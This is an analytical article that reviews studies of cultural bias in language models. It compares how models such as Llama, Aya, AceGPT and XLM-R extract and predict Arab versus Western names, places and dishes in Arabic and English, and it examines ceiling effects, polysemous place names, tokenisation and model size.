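Newer chatbots seem to need less help to answer in line with Arab culture. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues had native Arabic speakers rate answers to 1,623 culturally sensitive Arabic prompts. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 out of 5, about the same as Fanar 2.0, the best of the Arabic-centred models. When one added sentence told Gemini to answer from Arab cultural norms, its score rose to 4.57, as estimated by a model trained on the human ratings. The ratings cover opinions and advice, so they don't show whether Gemini would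 do well on CAMeL's blanks. But they make it risky to assume that newer models still fail to respond to an Arab cue, as a 2024 model did.

### The missing comparisons

CAMeL has Arab-context sentences and neutral ones, but none in which only a Western entity fits, so its results can't show whether the models failed to use Arab cues in particular or cues in general. Suppose a model scored 52% after "an Arab city called" and 54% after "an American city called". The problem would be that it handles Arabic sentences poorly, and calling it biased towards the West would be misleading. If the second score were 95%, the case for bias would be much stronger.

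Similarly, testing only in Arabic leaves the cause of the errors unclear. A model may miss an Arab town because it learned little about Arab places, or because the town's name is hard to recognise in Arabic script. The first problem should persist in English, while the second might disappear. Arab users also can't use the results to decide which language to choose, since they fill only the Arabic half of the four-cell table. Naous and Xu translated the entities and sentences into English to fill the other half.

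## The same texts in Arabic and English

CAMeL-2, the dataset that supplies the English half of the table, contains 58,086 entities and 367 texts, each in Arabic and English. This let Naous and Xu put the same entity, such as a town, into the same text and change only the language. They used the dataset for three tasks: copying out an entity, marking names and filling in a blank. In the first two, models usually recognised Arab entities better in English than in Arabic, and the difference between Arab and Western entities was usually smaller in English. Some features of the test probably favour English.

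All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in Arabic. *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored around 94% to 95% in both Standard Arabic and dialect on a different, multiple-choice test of Arab culture. That test doesn't measure whether they still find Western names more easily than Arab ones.

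### Building the pairs

Naous and Xu took the entities in the Arabic-only dataset, except clothing, and nearly tripled their number. Most of the new dishes, drinks, authors, clubs and places of worship came from Wikipedia, which groups articles into national categories such as "Syrian cuisine" and "Irish cuisine". The researchers used the article titles, so "Mandi (food)" became "Mandi", and removed articles about chefs and restaurants by hand. They took first names from the first word or two of the titles of articles about politicians, athletes, actors and writers. The annotators marked each name as masculine or feminine, because other words in an Arabic sentence have to agree with its gender.

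The older dataset had 11,436 Western locations but only 1,061 Arab ones, so Naous and Xu added Arab places from OpenStreetMap, a public map database that gives their names in both languages. They kept only one-word names from the map. This brought the Arab total to 23,765. About 95% of the Arab locations therefore come from a map that includes villages, suburbs and neighbourhoods, while the Western ones come from Wikidata's lists of cities. As a result, the culture gap on locations is partly a gap between small Arab places and larger Western ones. This matters less for the language gap, which compares the same places in Arabic and English.

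Naous and Xu translated the 250 Arab-context sentences of the older test into English for blank-filling and name-marking. For extraction, they collected 117 longer posts from X, written in July and August 2024, that mention an entity without saying what it is. In one, the writer has decided to make something under their mother's supervision, because she insists on cooking alone even though she is tired. The model has to infer from the mention of cooking that this is a dish.

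The researchers found these posts by searching for Arab entities, then swapped in others. For example, a delegation visiting Sheikh Bahaa sounds natural if it comes from a Lebanese village but odd if it comes from Atlanta. If this difference affects the models, it should help them with the Arab entities, so it can't easily explain a result that favours the Western ones.

### Copying out the entity

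For each type of entity, Naous and Xu randomly chose up to 1,000 Arab and 1,000 Western examples and put each into about 15 texts. A large type such as locations produced roughly 15,000 texts per culture in each language. The prompt named the type to look for. For places of worship, it asked for either a mosque or a church, so that comparison involves two slightly different questions. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) later reused the prompt for nine Asian languages. Its version required the model to reply with only the entity, or with "None" if it found nothing.

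These are the results, in percent, for Llama-3.3-70b, a multilingual model from Meta. The gaps are calculated from the scores because at least one of the differences printed in the paper, for another model, is off by a point.

| Entity type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Culture gap, Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English | Culture gap, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 92.62 | 90.28 | −2.34 | 98.99 | 99.16 | +0.17 |
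| Drinks | 82.65 | 78.19 | −4.46 | 99.14 | 97.71 | −1.43 |
| Food | 84.08 | 84.71 | +0.63 | 95.84 | 98.21 | +2.37 |
| Locations | 80.66 | 95.59 | +14.93 | 98.58 | 99.89 | +1.31 |
| Women's names | 63.38 | 77.39 | +14.01 | 99.86 | 99.14 | −0.72 |
| Men's names | 75.45 | 76.23 | +0.78 | 99.43 | 99.78 | +0.35 |
| Football clubs | 68.58 | 79.01 | +10.43 | 92.77 | 96.02 | +3.25 |
| Places of worship | 82.49 | 82.98 | +0.49 | 98.52 | 97.69 | −0.83 |
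| Average | 78.74 | 83.05 | +4.31 | 97.89 | 98.45 | +0.56 |

Llama found more Arab entities in English than in Arabic in every row. The difference was smallest for authors, at about 6 points, and largest for women's names, at about 36.

The culture gap in Arabic varies much more between entity types. Locations, women's names and football clubs have gaps of 10 to 15 points. The other five types have gaps of less than 5 points, and in two of these, authors and drinks, Llama did better on the Arab entities.

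Llama also did much better on Western entities in English. Accuracy rose by an average of 19.2 points on Arab entities and 15.4 points on Western ones, so about four fifths of the improvement on Arab entities was not specific to Arab culture. In Arabic, the model missed nearly 23% of Western women's names, though a model trained mostly on English should recognize them; in English, it missed fewer than 1%. Later work can easily leave out this broader improvement. For example, *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites the experiment for its finding that gaps between the cultures are smaller in English. That is true of Llama, but the larger effect is that it handled entities from both cultures far better in English.

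### Two models with a different pattern

Aya-23-35b is a multilingual model with half as many parameters as Llama. AceGPT-v2-70b is a version of Llama 3 with further training on Arabic. Their average accuracy on Arab entities also rose in English, from 74.4% to 81.7% for Aya and from 82.6% to 91.8% for AceGPT. The separate types are less consistent:

| Entity type | Aya: culture gap, Arabic | Aya: culture gap, English | Aya: language gap | AceGPT: culture gap, Arabic | AceGPT: culture gap, English | AceGPT: language gap |
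|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | −2.7 | +2.7 | −12.7 | −6.6 | +6.9 | −0.8 |
| Drinks | +12.8 | −0.4 | +13.7 | −7.6 | −2.6 | +9.2 |
| Food | −3.0 | +8.1 | +2.0 | −9.1 | +2.1 | +6.8 |
| Locations | +10.5 | +2.6 | +9.3 | +11.4 | +1.1 | +19.3 |
| Women's names | +8.5 | −3.9 | +11.1 | +11.1 | −0.8 | +22.1 |
| Men's names | +1.2 | +0.9 | −6.6 | +2.8 | −0.1 | +9.5 |
| Football clubs | +6.0 | −4.0 | +33.9 | −5.9 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
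| Places of worship | −3.1 | +3.4 | +7.6 | +1.6 | +5.4 | −0.8 |
| Average | +3.8 | +1.2 | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.9 | +9.2 |

Aya was clearly better in Arabic on Arab authors and men's names. Its average advantage in English depends heavily on football clubs, where its accuracy on Arab clubs was 48% in Arabic and 82% in English. Without clubs, the average gap between the languages falls from 7.3 points to 3.5. Someone using Aya to find authors in an Arabic text would do better to leave it in Arabic, while for dishes the language would hardly matter.

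In Arabic, AceGPT did worse on Arab locations and women's names than on Western ones, but better on Arab authors, dishes, drinks and clubs. These gaps nearly cancelled out, averaging −0.3 points (Western minus Arab accuracy). In English, average accuracy was 11.3 points higher on Western entities and 9.2 points higher on Arab ones, which shifted the average gap slightly in favour of Western entities, to +1.9.

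This seems to contradict Naous and Xu, who describe AceGPT's gaps as much smaller in English. The difference comes from how the gaps are averaged. If gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, AceGPT's average gap falls from 7.0 points in Arabic to 2.7 in English. This is arguably the better measure of equal treatment, because finding more Arab dishes doesn't help someone whose town the model keeps missing. But it can't show whether the model favours Western culture, because it counts a gap the same in either direction.

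The evidence of such a lean is weak for these three generative models. Across the eight types and three models, Western entities scored higher in 15 of 24 comparisons in each language. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) summarises the study as an attempt to quantify favouritism towards Western culture. Yet in Arabic, all three models did better on Arab authors than on Western ones, and two did better on Arab food and drinks. All three did worse on Arab locations and women's names than on Western ones, with gaps of 8.5 to 15 points in Arabic.

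Naous and Xu suggest that extra Arabic training may have made Aya and AceGPT better than Llama on Arab food and places of worship. The scores support this only for AceGPT on food, where it got 88.6% and Llama got 84.1%. Aya got 70.9% on food, and neither Aya nor AceGPT beat Llama on mosques.

### Marking the names in a sentence

The encoders lean towards the West more consistently. When XLM-R-large had to mark names in Arabic sentences, it had a higher F1 on the Western entities for all eight types:

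| Entity type | Arab F1, in Arabic | Western F1, in Arabic | Culture gap, Arabic | Arab F1, in English | Western F1, in English | Culture gap, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 64.1 | 91.3 | +27.3 | 89.5 | 95.7 | +6.2 |
| Women's names | 62.2 | 82.7 | +20.4 | 97.9 | 96.4 | −1.5 |
| Food | 63.8 | 73.6 | +9.8 | 91.6 | 90.5 | −1.1 |
| Places of worship | 95.3 | 97.1 | +1.8 | 94.3 | 95.8 | +1.4 |
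| Average of all eight types | 73.7 | 84.3 | +10.6 | 93.4 | 93.7 | +0.3 |

A related multilingual encoder, XLM-V, also had large gaps in Arabic, about 25 points on locations and 27 on women's names. ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic text, had the widest location gap of the three, almost 29 points. A model can evidently do better on Western places in Arabic even without exposure to English.

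The encoders' training examples differed considerably between the two languages. For people, authors and locations, Naous and Xu used existing collections of labelled text: ANERCorp for Arabic and CoNLL-2003 for English. No such collections covered dishes, drinks, clubs and places of worship. For these, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia articles and had a program label the entity wherever it appeared, a method called distant supervision. It produced far more English examples:

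| Entity type | Arabic training examples | English training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drinks | 6,908 | 27,635 |
| Places of worship | 2,655 | 12,623 |
| Football clubs | 2,484 | 18,585 |

XLM-R's F1 on Arab food was almost 28 points higher in English than in Arabic. The English version was trained on four times as many examples, which could explain some of the gap. It also did better on food and drinks in held-out Wikipedia sentences, with an F1 of 90 against 77 for the Arabic version.

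More examples didn't always help, though. On the held-back sentences about football clubs, the Arabic version scored slightly higher than the English one, 86 to 82, with about a seventh as much training data. But in the main test, XLM-R marked Arab clubs much better in English, by almost 18 points. The amount of training data therefore can't explain that difference by itself. The content of the examples might explain it, since Wikipedia articles are quite unlike posts on X.

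These differences don't distort the culture gaps within one language. Naous and Xu also excluded from the test any entity that appeared in the training examples, so the encoder could not succeed by memorising Western names from those examples.

### Ceiling effects

For Llama, the culture gap on locations fell from 15 points in Arabic to about 1 in English, which looks as if English almost eliminated the inequality. The errors give a different impression:

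| Llama-3.3-70b on locations | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Arab locations missed | 19.34% | 1.42% |
| Western locations missed | 4.41% | 0.11% |
| Difference in points | 14.93 | 1.31 |
| Arab error rate divided by Western error rate | 4.4 | 12.9 |

The model was about 4 times as likely to miss an Arab location as a Western one when the text was in Arabic, and about 13 times as likely when it was in English.

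The two measures disagree because of a **ceiling effect**: when scores approach the maximum, there is little room left for them to differ. If accuracy on Arab entities is $A$ percent, the culture gap can't be larger than

$$100-A$$

For locations in the English texts, the largest possible gap is 1.42 points, and the actual gap of 1.31 is 92% of that. In Arabic, the gap was 77% of the largest possible value. When scores are near the ceiling, a small gap may therefore mean either that the model treats the two groups alike or that the texts were too easy to reveal a difference.

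But the ratio of 13 is based on few errors. With roughly 15,000 texts, 0.11% is about 16 errors, and a single Western town that Llama missed in every text where it appeared would account for nearly all of them. One more such town would cut the ratio to about 7. The other models don't show the same increase either. Aya's ratio on locations fell from 2.2 in Arabic to 1.4 in English, and AceGPT's stayed at about 2.

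Llama's average over all eight types is steadier. Its error rate on Arab entities fell from 21.3% in Arabic to 2.1% in English, and its rate on Western entities fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. Both rates fell by about nine tenths, so the ratio of the Arab rate to the Western rate rose only from about 1.25 to 1.36. By that measure, Llama treated the two cultures no more equally in English.

The right measure depends on the question. A company that scans posts for Arab place names needs the error rate, and the ratio to Western errors is irrelevant to it. Out of 1,000 mentions, Llama would miss about 193 in Arabic and 14 in English. Testing whether English makes a model treat cultures equally requires harder English texts, on which Llama makes enough mistakes for a comparison.

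Aya's English scores were further from perfect. It got about 90% of Arab locations and 93% of Western ones right, a gap of 2.6 points when nearly 10 were possible. So on locations, at least, very high scores don't fully explain why the gap narrowed.

### English instructions for Arabic texts

In the Arabic condition of the extraction test, every model except JAIS received its instruction in English, so these models also had to switch between languages. JAIS received an Arabic instruction because it did better with one. Someone writing in Arabic would normally give the instruction in Arabic too, and some of the other models might also have done better with an Arabic instruction.

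The English instruction could also have affected the form of the answer. In *Camellia*, Naous and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the entity exactly. If Naous and Xu used the same rule, a model that found the Arabic for "Fatima" but replied in Latin letters would have been marked wrong. Such replies seem more likely when the instruction is in English. This might explain why Llama missed so many ordinary Western women's names in Arabic, but checking this would require the model's answers. The makloube example shows that at least some of the mistakes were failures to find the entity.

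Both problems mainly affect the language gap. Arab and Western entities appeared in the same Arabic texts, usually with the same instruction, so a general difficulty with the format should lower both scores. Something specific to the entities would have to explain why the gap between Arab and Western entities was 15 points for locations but less than 1 point for food.

Translation may also have raised the English scores. The original posts are informal, and the one about cooking is in colloquial Arabic, which many models handle less well than formal written Arabic. A translator has to turn dialect into readable English, which is probably closer to the text that models handle best. The English can be clumsy (in the cooking post, the favourite son "has salty taste"), but Llama's English scores were so high that clumsy wording can't have hurt them much. Part of the gap between the languages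 could therefore come from comparing dialect with ordinary English. Testing the models on the same posts rewritten in formal Arabic would show how large that part is.

### Where "Arab" stands in the sentence

For blank-filling, Naous and Xu reused the Cultural Bias Score, which measures how often a model gives the Western entity a higher probability than the Arab one. The score was lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, falling as low as 15% to 30% for names and locations. Food and drinks were the exception, with high scores in both languages. Naous and Xu conclude that models adapt better to Arab contexts in English.

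Word order may explain some of this. In the original test, Naous and colleagues gave generative models only the words before the blank. One of Naous and Xu's sample sentences is "I was in the Arab city of [blank] a few days ago" in English, but the Arabic order is closer to "in the city of [blank] the Arab". Under the same procedure, a generative model would be given the word "Arab" in English but would have to guess the culture in Arabic.

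The problem is smaller if Naous and Xu reused the earlier test's rewritten sentences for generative models, but the sample sentence they print still has "Arab" after the blank.

The exception for food fits this explanation. In both the Arabic and English versions of the sample food sentence, the writer says that today's lunch is Arab before naming what they cooked. If most food sentences work like this, English gives generative models no extra clue, and its advantage should be smaller for food than for locations. However, two sample sentences are too few to establish this.

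Word order also can't explain the whole result. Naous and Xu report better adaptation in English for all their models, including XLM-R, which is an encoder and so receives the word "Arab" in either language.

The original test's averaging may also have affected the results, because it can favour names that break into many pieces. Arab names in English spelling may well break into more pieces than familiar Western ones, which would lower the bias score in English. But averaging should then have lowered the score for Arab dishes too, and English helped least with food.

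*Camellia* multiplied the probabilities instead, which tends to penalise long names. Its bias scores were generally higher in English than in the Asian languages. Its sentences, languages and models were also different, so this doesn't prove that the scoring caused the reversal. But the reversal makes the English advantage in blank-filling less certain than the one in extraction, which doesn't depend on comparing the probabilities of long and short names.

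A fairer comparison would put all the useful clues before the blank in both languages, but this is hard to do. In their slides, Naous and Xu use the sentence "My grandma is Arab, for dinner she always makes us [blank]". "Arab" comes before the blank in both versions, but "for dinner" comes after it in the Arabic one, so a generative model given only the text before the blank has no indication that the meal is dinner.

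## Why the gap is wider in Arabic, and what model size changes

To find out why models have more trouble with Arab entities in Arabic, Naous and Xu looked at four properties of an entity's name: how often it occurs in web text, whether it is also an ordinary Arabic word, whether it is a word in another language that uses the Arabic script, and how many tokens it takes. Accuracy varied with all four. The evidence is strongest for names that are also ordinary words, and the other three results may partly reflect the same problem. These are correlations, but some experiments from 2025 and 2026 help show which properties could be causes.

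### Very common names are hard too

A model may fail to recognize Arab towns and dishes because its training data rarely mention them. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge* (2025) argues that cultural facts transfer more easily between languages if they appear often in the pre-training data. If recognition works the same way, models should be more accurate on Arab entities that are mentioned more often, and training on more Arabic text should remove the bias.

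The leading multilingual models' pre-training data is not public, so Naous and Xu counted how often each entity appears in mC4, a public collection of web pages sorted by language. Its Arabic part has 0.96 billion lines and its English part has 3.1 billion. They then grouped the entities by number of occurrences (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and averaged each model's extraction accuracy within each group.

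Models generally did best on entities with about 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. As expected, they could do badly on entities with fewer than ten, most noticeably on names and dishes in Arabic. But accuracy also dropped above a million occurrences, and much more steeply in Arabic than in English. Blank-filling in Arabic gave a similar result, with the highest Cultural Bias Score for the most frequent Arab entities, which means models preferred Western entities to these most often.

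The counts include every occurrence of a string of letters, whatever it means, so a search for makloube also finds the same word used to mean "flipped". A village whose name means "new" could have a count in the millions even if hardly any web page mentions the village. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a model can learn too much about a town.

Suppose a name occurs 2 million times and refers to the village in 500 of them. Ten times as much text of the same kind would contain 5,000 mentions of the village, but also about 20 million occurrences of the adjective, so the village would still account for one occurrence in 4,000. The extra text might still help the model by giving it 5,000 examples instead of 500, but it wouldn't make the village a likelier reading of the word, as text that mentions more villages would.

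The same thing occasionally happens in English. Naous and Xu found that models struggled with some very frequent Arab names and locations when filling English blanks, such as an Arab woman's name that is spelled "Asia" in English, like the continent.

### Towns called "New" and "Red"

Arabic has no capital letters, which in English usually distinguish the town of Reading from the activity of reading. Writers of Arabic also usually leave out the optional marks for short vowels, so the same letters can stand for *jamal*, "camel", or *jumal*, "paragraphs", as *ALHD* (2025) illustrates. Names rarely get the marks either. *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (2025) found none on 99.45% of the entries in its dataset.

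The Arabic place name *Matrooha* also means "proposed", so "My grandmother lives in Matrooha" and "The issue is proposed for discussion" contain the same word in Arabic. The word is polysemous (it has more than one meaning), and only the rest of the sentence shows which meaning applies. *Al-Hamraa*, another place name, also means "red".

Vowel marks would distinguish *jamal* from *jumal*, but they would help little with Matrooha, because the name is identical to the adjective and sounds the same. The lack of capital letters in Arabic matters more for that name.

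To measure how common such double uses are, Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent names, dishes and locations in each language and sampled 1,000 sentences for each. They ran a program that labels every word as a noun, adjective, verb or something else, and calculated the entropy of the labels:

$$H=-\sum_{i}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of occurrences with label $i$. Entropy is zero if a word always has the same role, and one bit if it divides its time equally between two roles. The last column below translates each result for personal names into a simpler case, with only two roles:

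| Text | Entropy for names (bits) | Two-role split with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.799 | 76% and 24% |
| English, all in lower case | 0.267 | 95% and 5% |
| English, normal capitals | 0.104 | 99% and 1% |

Removing the capitals from English raises the entropy by 0.163 bits, less than a quarter of the 0.695-bit difference between normal English and Arabic. Most of the difference must come from something else, probably the names themselves. Karim and Said are also everyday Arabic adjectives meaning "generous" and "happy", whereas few English speakers attach any meaning to "Jessica".

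The size of the difference is less certain than its three decimal places imply. Naous and Xu used one labelling program for Arabic and another for English, and the Arabic program can make errors because of the same ambiguity they wanted to measure. If it labels the name Karim as the adjective spelled the same way, the measured entropy goes up.

### Accuracy by country

Place names allow a closer test because their origins differ between Arab countries. Many towns in Lebanon and Syria have names from older languages. Beirut, for example, comes from Phoenician and has no other meaning in Arabic. Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent locations in each Arab country, checked in the Almaany dictionary whether each name was also an Arabic word with several meanings, and ran the extraction test with Llama-3.3-70b.

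Accuracy in Arabic was lower for countries where a larger share of place names had more than one meaning, and it fell to between 40% and 60% where that share was highest. The Comoros, whose place names come from Comorian, had some of the best results. Accuracy was near 90% for all Western countries, because their place names are transliterations that rarely match an Arabic word. The Arab locations did not cause this problem in English.

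The Comoros result is hard to explain by exposure in the training data. Arabic web pages presumably cover Egyptian or Saudi towns far more than Comorian ones, so if exposure mattered most, the Comoros should have come near the bottom.

The low scores don't describe typical Arab towns, since the same model got about 81% right in Arabic on a random sample of Arab locations. Naous and Xu chose the most frequent strings, which favoured names that are also common words. A tiny place called "New" can displace a city from a country's top 100. They also kept only one-word names from the map, which removed terms such as "hill" or "valley" that might have helped the model recognise that a place name was coming.

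Something besides double meanings must also differ between these countries. On frequent Arab locations as a whole, the largest models got up to about 70% of polysemous names right and about 90% of the others. If a double meaning lowered accuracy by the same 20 points for every name, no country would average below 70%, but some average 40% to 60%. The other meanings of names in those countries may be more common, or the model may have less information about the places.

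Frequent Arab place names without a second meaning scored near 90%, about as well as Western ones. Among frequent place names, most of the culture gap seems to come from those with a second meaning. A company that runs an Arabic place-name search could check its list of names against a dictionary and review the matches by hand.

The encoders XLM-R-large and ARBERT, which is Arabic-only, also marked fewer locations correctly in countries where many location names have more than one meaning. The sentences containing these names often state the type of entity, so a lack of context can't fully explain the errors. The encoders may have relied too much on the names' usual meanings.

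Some Western names are also ambiguous in Arabic script. "Ben" can also mean "son of" or ground coffee, and "Yvonne" can be spelled the same as "iPhone". Naous and Xu didn't test how models handle these names. If models missed "Ben" as often as they miss "Matrooha", culture would explain few of these errors.

Double meanings explain the gap between cultures much better than the gap between languages. Llama also missed many Western women's names in Arabic but almost none in English, even though very few of those names can have a second meaning in Arabic. Most of the extra misses in Arabic must have another cause, such as Llama's weaker Arabic or the English instruction.

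### Bigger models make the same kind of mistake less often

Naous and Xu also compared models of different sizes on the frequent Arab locations. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. They list these generative families with more than one size:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 3, 14, 32, 72 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 |
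| Aya-23 | 8, 35 |
| AceGPT-v2 | 8, 70 |
| JAIS | 13, 30 |

Accuracy rose with model size in every family tested, both for names with several meanings and for names with only one. But models of about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on names with several meanings, while most models, including smaller ones, got close to 90% on the others. For frequent Arab place names, having only one meaning evidently helped accuracy more than a large increase in model size did.

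The largest models missed roughly 30% of polysemous location names and 10% of the others. Even larger models might narrow this gap, because they have more room to improve on the polysemous names. The results don't show a model size at which the gap would disappear.

A newer test of look-alike words suggests that a larger model does not always help. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words. Some pairs share a meaning and others are false friends, such as the Arabic for "meat" and the Hebrew for "bread". In one task, the models had to say how the words were related. In the other, they had to decide whether one or both of a pair of sentences, one Arabic and one Hebrew, made sense.

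On the first task, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 improved considerably with size up to 14 billion parameters, but hardly at all beyond that. On the second, Qwen2.5 improved a lot between 14 and 32 billion, but Qwen3 did best at 8 billion and dropped sharply at 14 billion. Even two strong recent models, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, each got only about 58% of the false friends right in context, compared with about 90% of the pairs with a shared meaning.

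Liang and colleagues left out names of people and places, and judging whether a sentence makes sense is a different task from extracting a town's name from it. Their results therefore don't show how GPT-5.4 would do on Matrooha. But they make it unsafe to assume that a newer or bigger model no longer confuses words that look alike.

### A Moroccan town and the weight of a poem

Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use forms of the Arabic script, and multilingual models are trained on all of them together. An Arab name with no second meaning in Arabic may therefore still match a common word in another language. Naous and Xu's example is the Moroccan town of Ouezzane (they spell it "Ouzanne"). In their slides, the same string of letters appears in a sentence about visiting the town and in a Persian one about a poet checking the weight of her poem. The usual Persian spelling of "weight" is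 one letter shorter, so this isn't the best example, but such matches certainly exist.

To test for an effect, they added up how often each Arab entity occurs in the Persian, Urdu, Tajik, Pashto and Kurdish parts of mC4. Models generally did worse on entities with higher totals, both when extracting them from Arabic texts and when filling in blanks. The effect was clearest for locations and food. Performance on personal names was more stable, perhaps because speakers of these languages share many first names, so the word is still a name in Persian.

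These totals can't easily separate a foreign meaning from an Arabic one. Persian and Urdu have borrowed a great many Arabic words, including *jadid*, "new". A village name that is an ordinary adjective in Arabic will often be common in Persian for the same reason, and the model's errors could come entirely from the Arabic adjective. (Tajik probably contributes little either way, because most Tajik text today is in Cyrillic.)

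ARBERT is another reason for caution. Persian words can't have confused this Arabic-only model, yet its culture gap on locations was slightly wider than that of the multilingual XLM-R-large. Shared script may widen the gap in multilingual models, but a model can have a gap this wide without it. A better test would use names that have no second meaning in Arabic and compare those that match a common Persian word with those that don't.

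### How a common word becomes one token

Critics usually say that tokenisers cut Arabic into too many pieces. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) counted about 2.4 tokens per Arabic word and 1.5 to 1.6 per English word. Naous and Xu found a problem in the opposite case, when an Arab name fits into a single token.

A common way to build a tokeniser is byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts from the smallest units, usually bytes, and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. In a small invented example that uses letters instead of bytes, the sample contains the word j-d-y-d-h 50 times. It means "new" 49 times and names the village of Djedida once. The sample also contains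 the name of the village of Yoboki, y-w-b-w-k-y, once.

| Step | Most frequent pair (leftmost if tied) | "New" or Djedida | Yoboki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | j-d-y-d-h | y-w-b-w-k-y |
| 1 | j + d | jd-y-d-h | y-w-b-w-k-y |
| 2 | jd + y | jdy-d-h | y-w-b-w-k-y |
| 3 | jdy + d | jdyd-h | y-w-b-w-k-y |
| 4 | jdyd + h | jdydh | y-w-b-w-k-y |

If the developers stop after four merges, "new" is one token and Yoboki is six. Djedida also becomes one token, but only because the adjective is common. The model then starts with the same list of numbers for the village and the adjective, and its later layers have to use the context to distinguish the two.

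Naous and Xu grouped the names of Arab locations by how many tokens each takes up in Llama-3.3-70b, JAIS-13b and ARBERT. All three models did worst on one-token names, especially those with more than one meaning. They did better on names with more tokens, and the difference between names with several meanings and other names gradually shrank. According to Naous and Xu's slides, the models had less trouble with names of three or more tokens.

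They suggest that one-token names are harder because the tokeniser gives the place name and the ordinary word the same token. That can't be the whole explanation, because a tokeniser would normally split a longer name the same way in both meanings too. If it split Djedida into "jdy" and "dh", it would split the Arabic word for "new" the same way, and the two would be no easier to tell apart.

A simpler possibility is that the number of tokens in a name mostly reflects how common the string is. BPE turns the most frequent strings into single tokens, so the one-token names are largely the very frequent ones, many of which are also ordinary words. If so, the tokeniser result repeats the frequency result. Naous and Xu would need to compare one-token and two-token names with similar frequencies and similar second meanings to show that tokenisation does harm of its own.

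The researchers also compared models by the number of Arabic tokens in their vocabularies. On one-token names, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and those with very large ones did much worse. The problem was most obvious in ARBERT, which has 93,000 Arabic tokens. Their explanation is that a larger vocabulary allows more merges, so more of the common words that double as names become single tokens.

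This is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. The models differ in size, age, training text and task, since ARBERT marks names and JAIS copies them out. They are also not tested on the same names, because a name that is one token for ARBERT may be three for Llama. XLM-V, which its developers built with a larger vocabulary to improve on XLM-R, marked Arab locations in Arabic about as well as XLM-R-large (an F1 of 64.6 against 64.1), although it is the smaller type of model. That would be surprising if large vocabularies were very harmful.

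### Experiments that could settle the cause

A village called "New" differs from Beirut in many ways besides its name's second meaning. It is smaller and less famous, and its name has a different history and different tokens. To find the cause, researchers need to change one of these factors and hold the rest constant.

Liang and colleagues **added vowel marks** to their Arabic and Hebrew words and sentences, which tests how much the missing vowels matter. The marks had little effect when models judged how two words are related, changing scores by −7 to +4 points across 16 models. But several of the best models did far worse at judging which sentences make sense. GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 33%, which is what guessing among three answers would give, and Gemma-4-31B fell from 80% to 37%.

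The marks probably made the sentences harder to interpret because the marked text was unfamiliar or because the programs that added the marks made errors. Gemma's mistakes suggest a problem of this kind. When both languages had marks, it often accepted only the Hebrew sentence, even where the Arabic one was correct. The experiment therefore shows that marks are not a ready-made fix, but it doesn't show whether correct marks would help a model that had learned to use them. It also provides little evidence about names like Matrooha, which sound the same in either meaning.

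Swapping names is a more promising test. Naous and Xu already put different entities into the same text, but their polysemous names also differ from the others in fame and frequency. Invented towns would avoid this problem. One town could be named with an ordinary Arabic adjective and the other with a meaningless string of the same length and token count. No model could have learned anything about either town, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the name itself.

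A similar experiment exists for English. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names of people that are one letter away from the name of something else. Adomite, for instance, is a surname that resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short texts that could be about a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site, and asked models to find the personal information. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names. These are the percentages of names that four of the models found:

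| Model | Names like places | Names like organisations | Names like minerals | All ambiguous names | Popular first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98 | 65 | 58 | 86 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 68 | 47 | 81 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 59 | 12 | 72 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 76 | 60 | 87 | 86.5 |

Even in English, with names capitalized, models newer than those Naous and Xu tested can therefore miss names that resemble other words. The confusion depends heavily on the type of word. GPT-5 found most of the names that resemble place names but only 12% of those that resemble minerals. Model size again doesn't reliably predict performance, since GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5. Llama scored high, but about 4.5% of the names it reported were wrong, compared with 0.02% for GPT-5.

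Some of the texts are hard for people too. When Pham and colleagues asked volunteers about some of the names that models often got wrong, the volunteers recognised only about two thirds of them. The popular first names are also far more common than the ambiguous ones, so rarity could explain some of the difference. For mineral-like names, most models did better as the names became more common, up to a point, and then did worse, much as in the Arabic frequency results.

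**Splitting the same word into different tokens** would test the tokeniser's effect without training a new model. A researcher could give Llama the word Djedida as three tokens instead of one and see whether accuracy improves. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that chat-style models kept much of their performance on English prompts split into unusual tokens, though they appeared to treat the words as misspelled.

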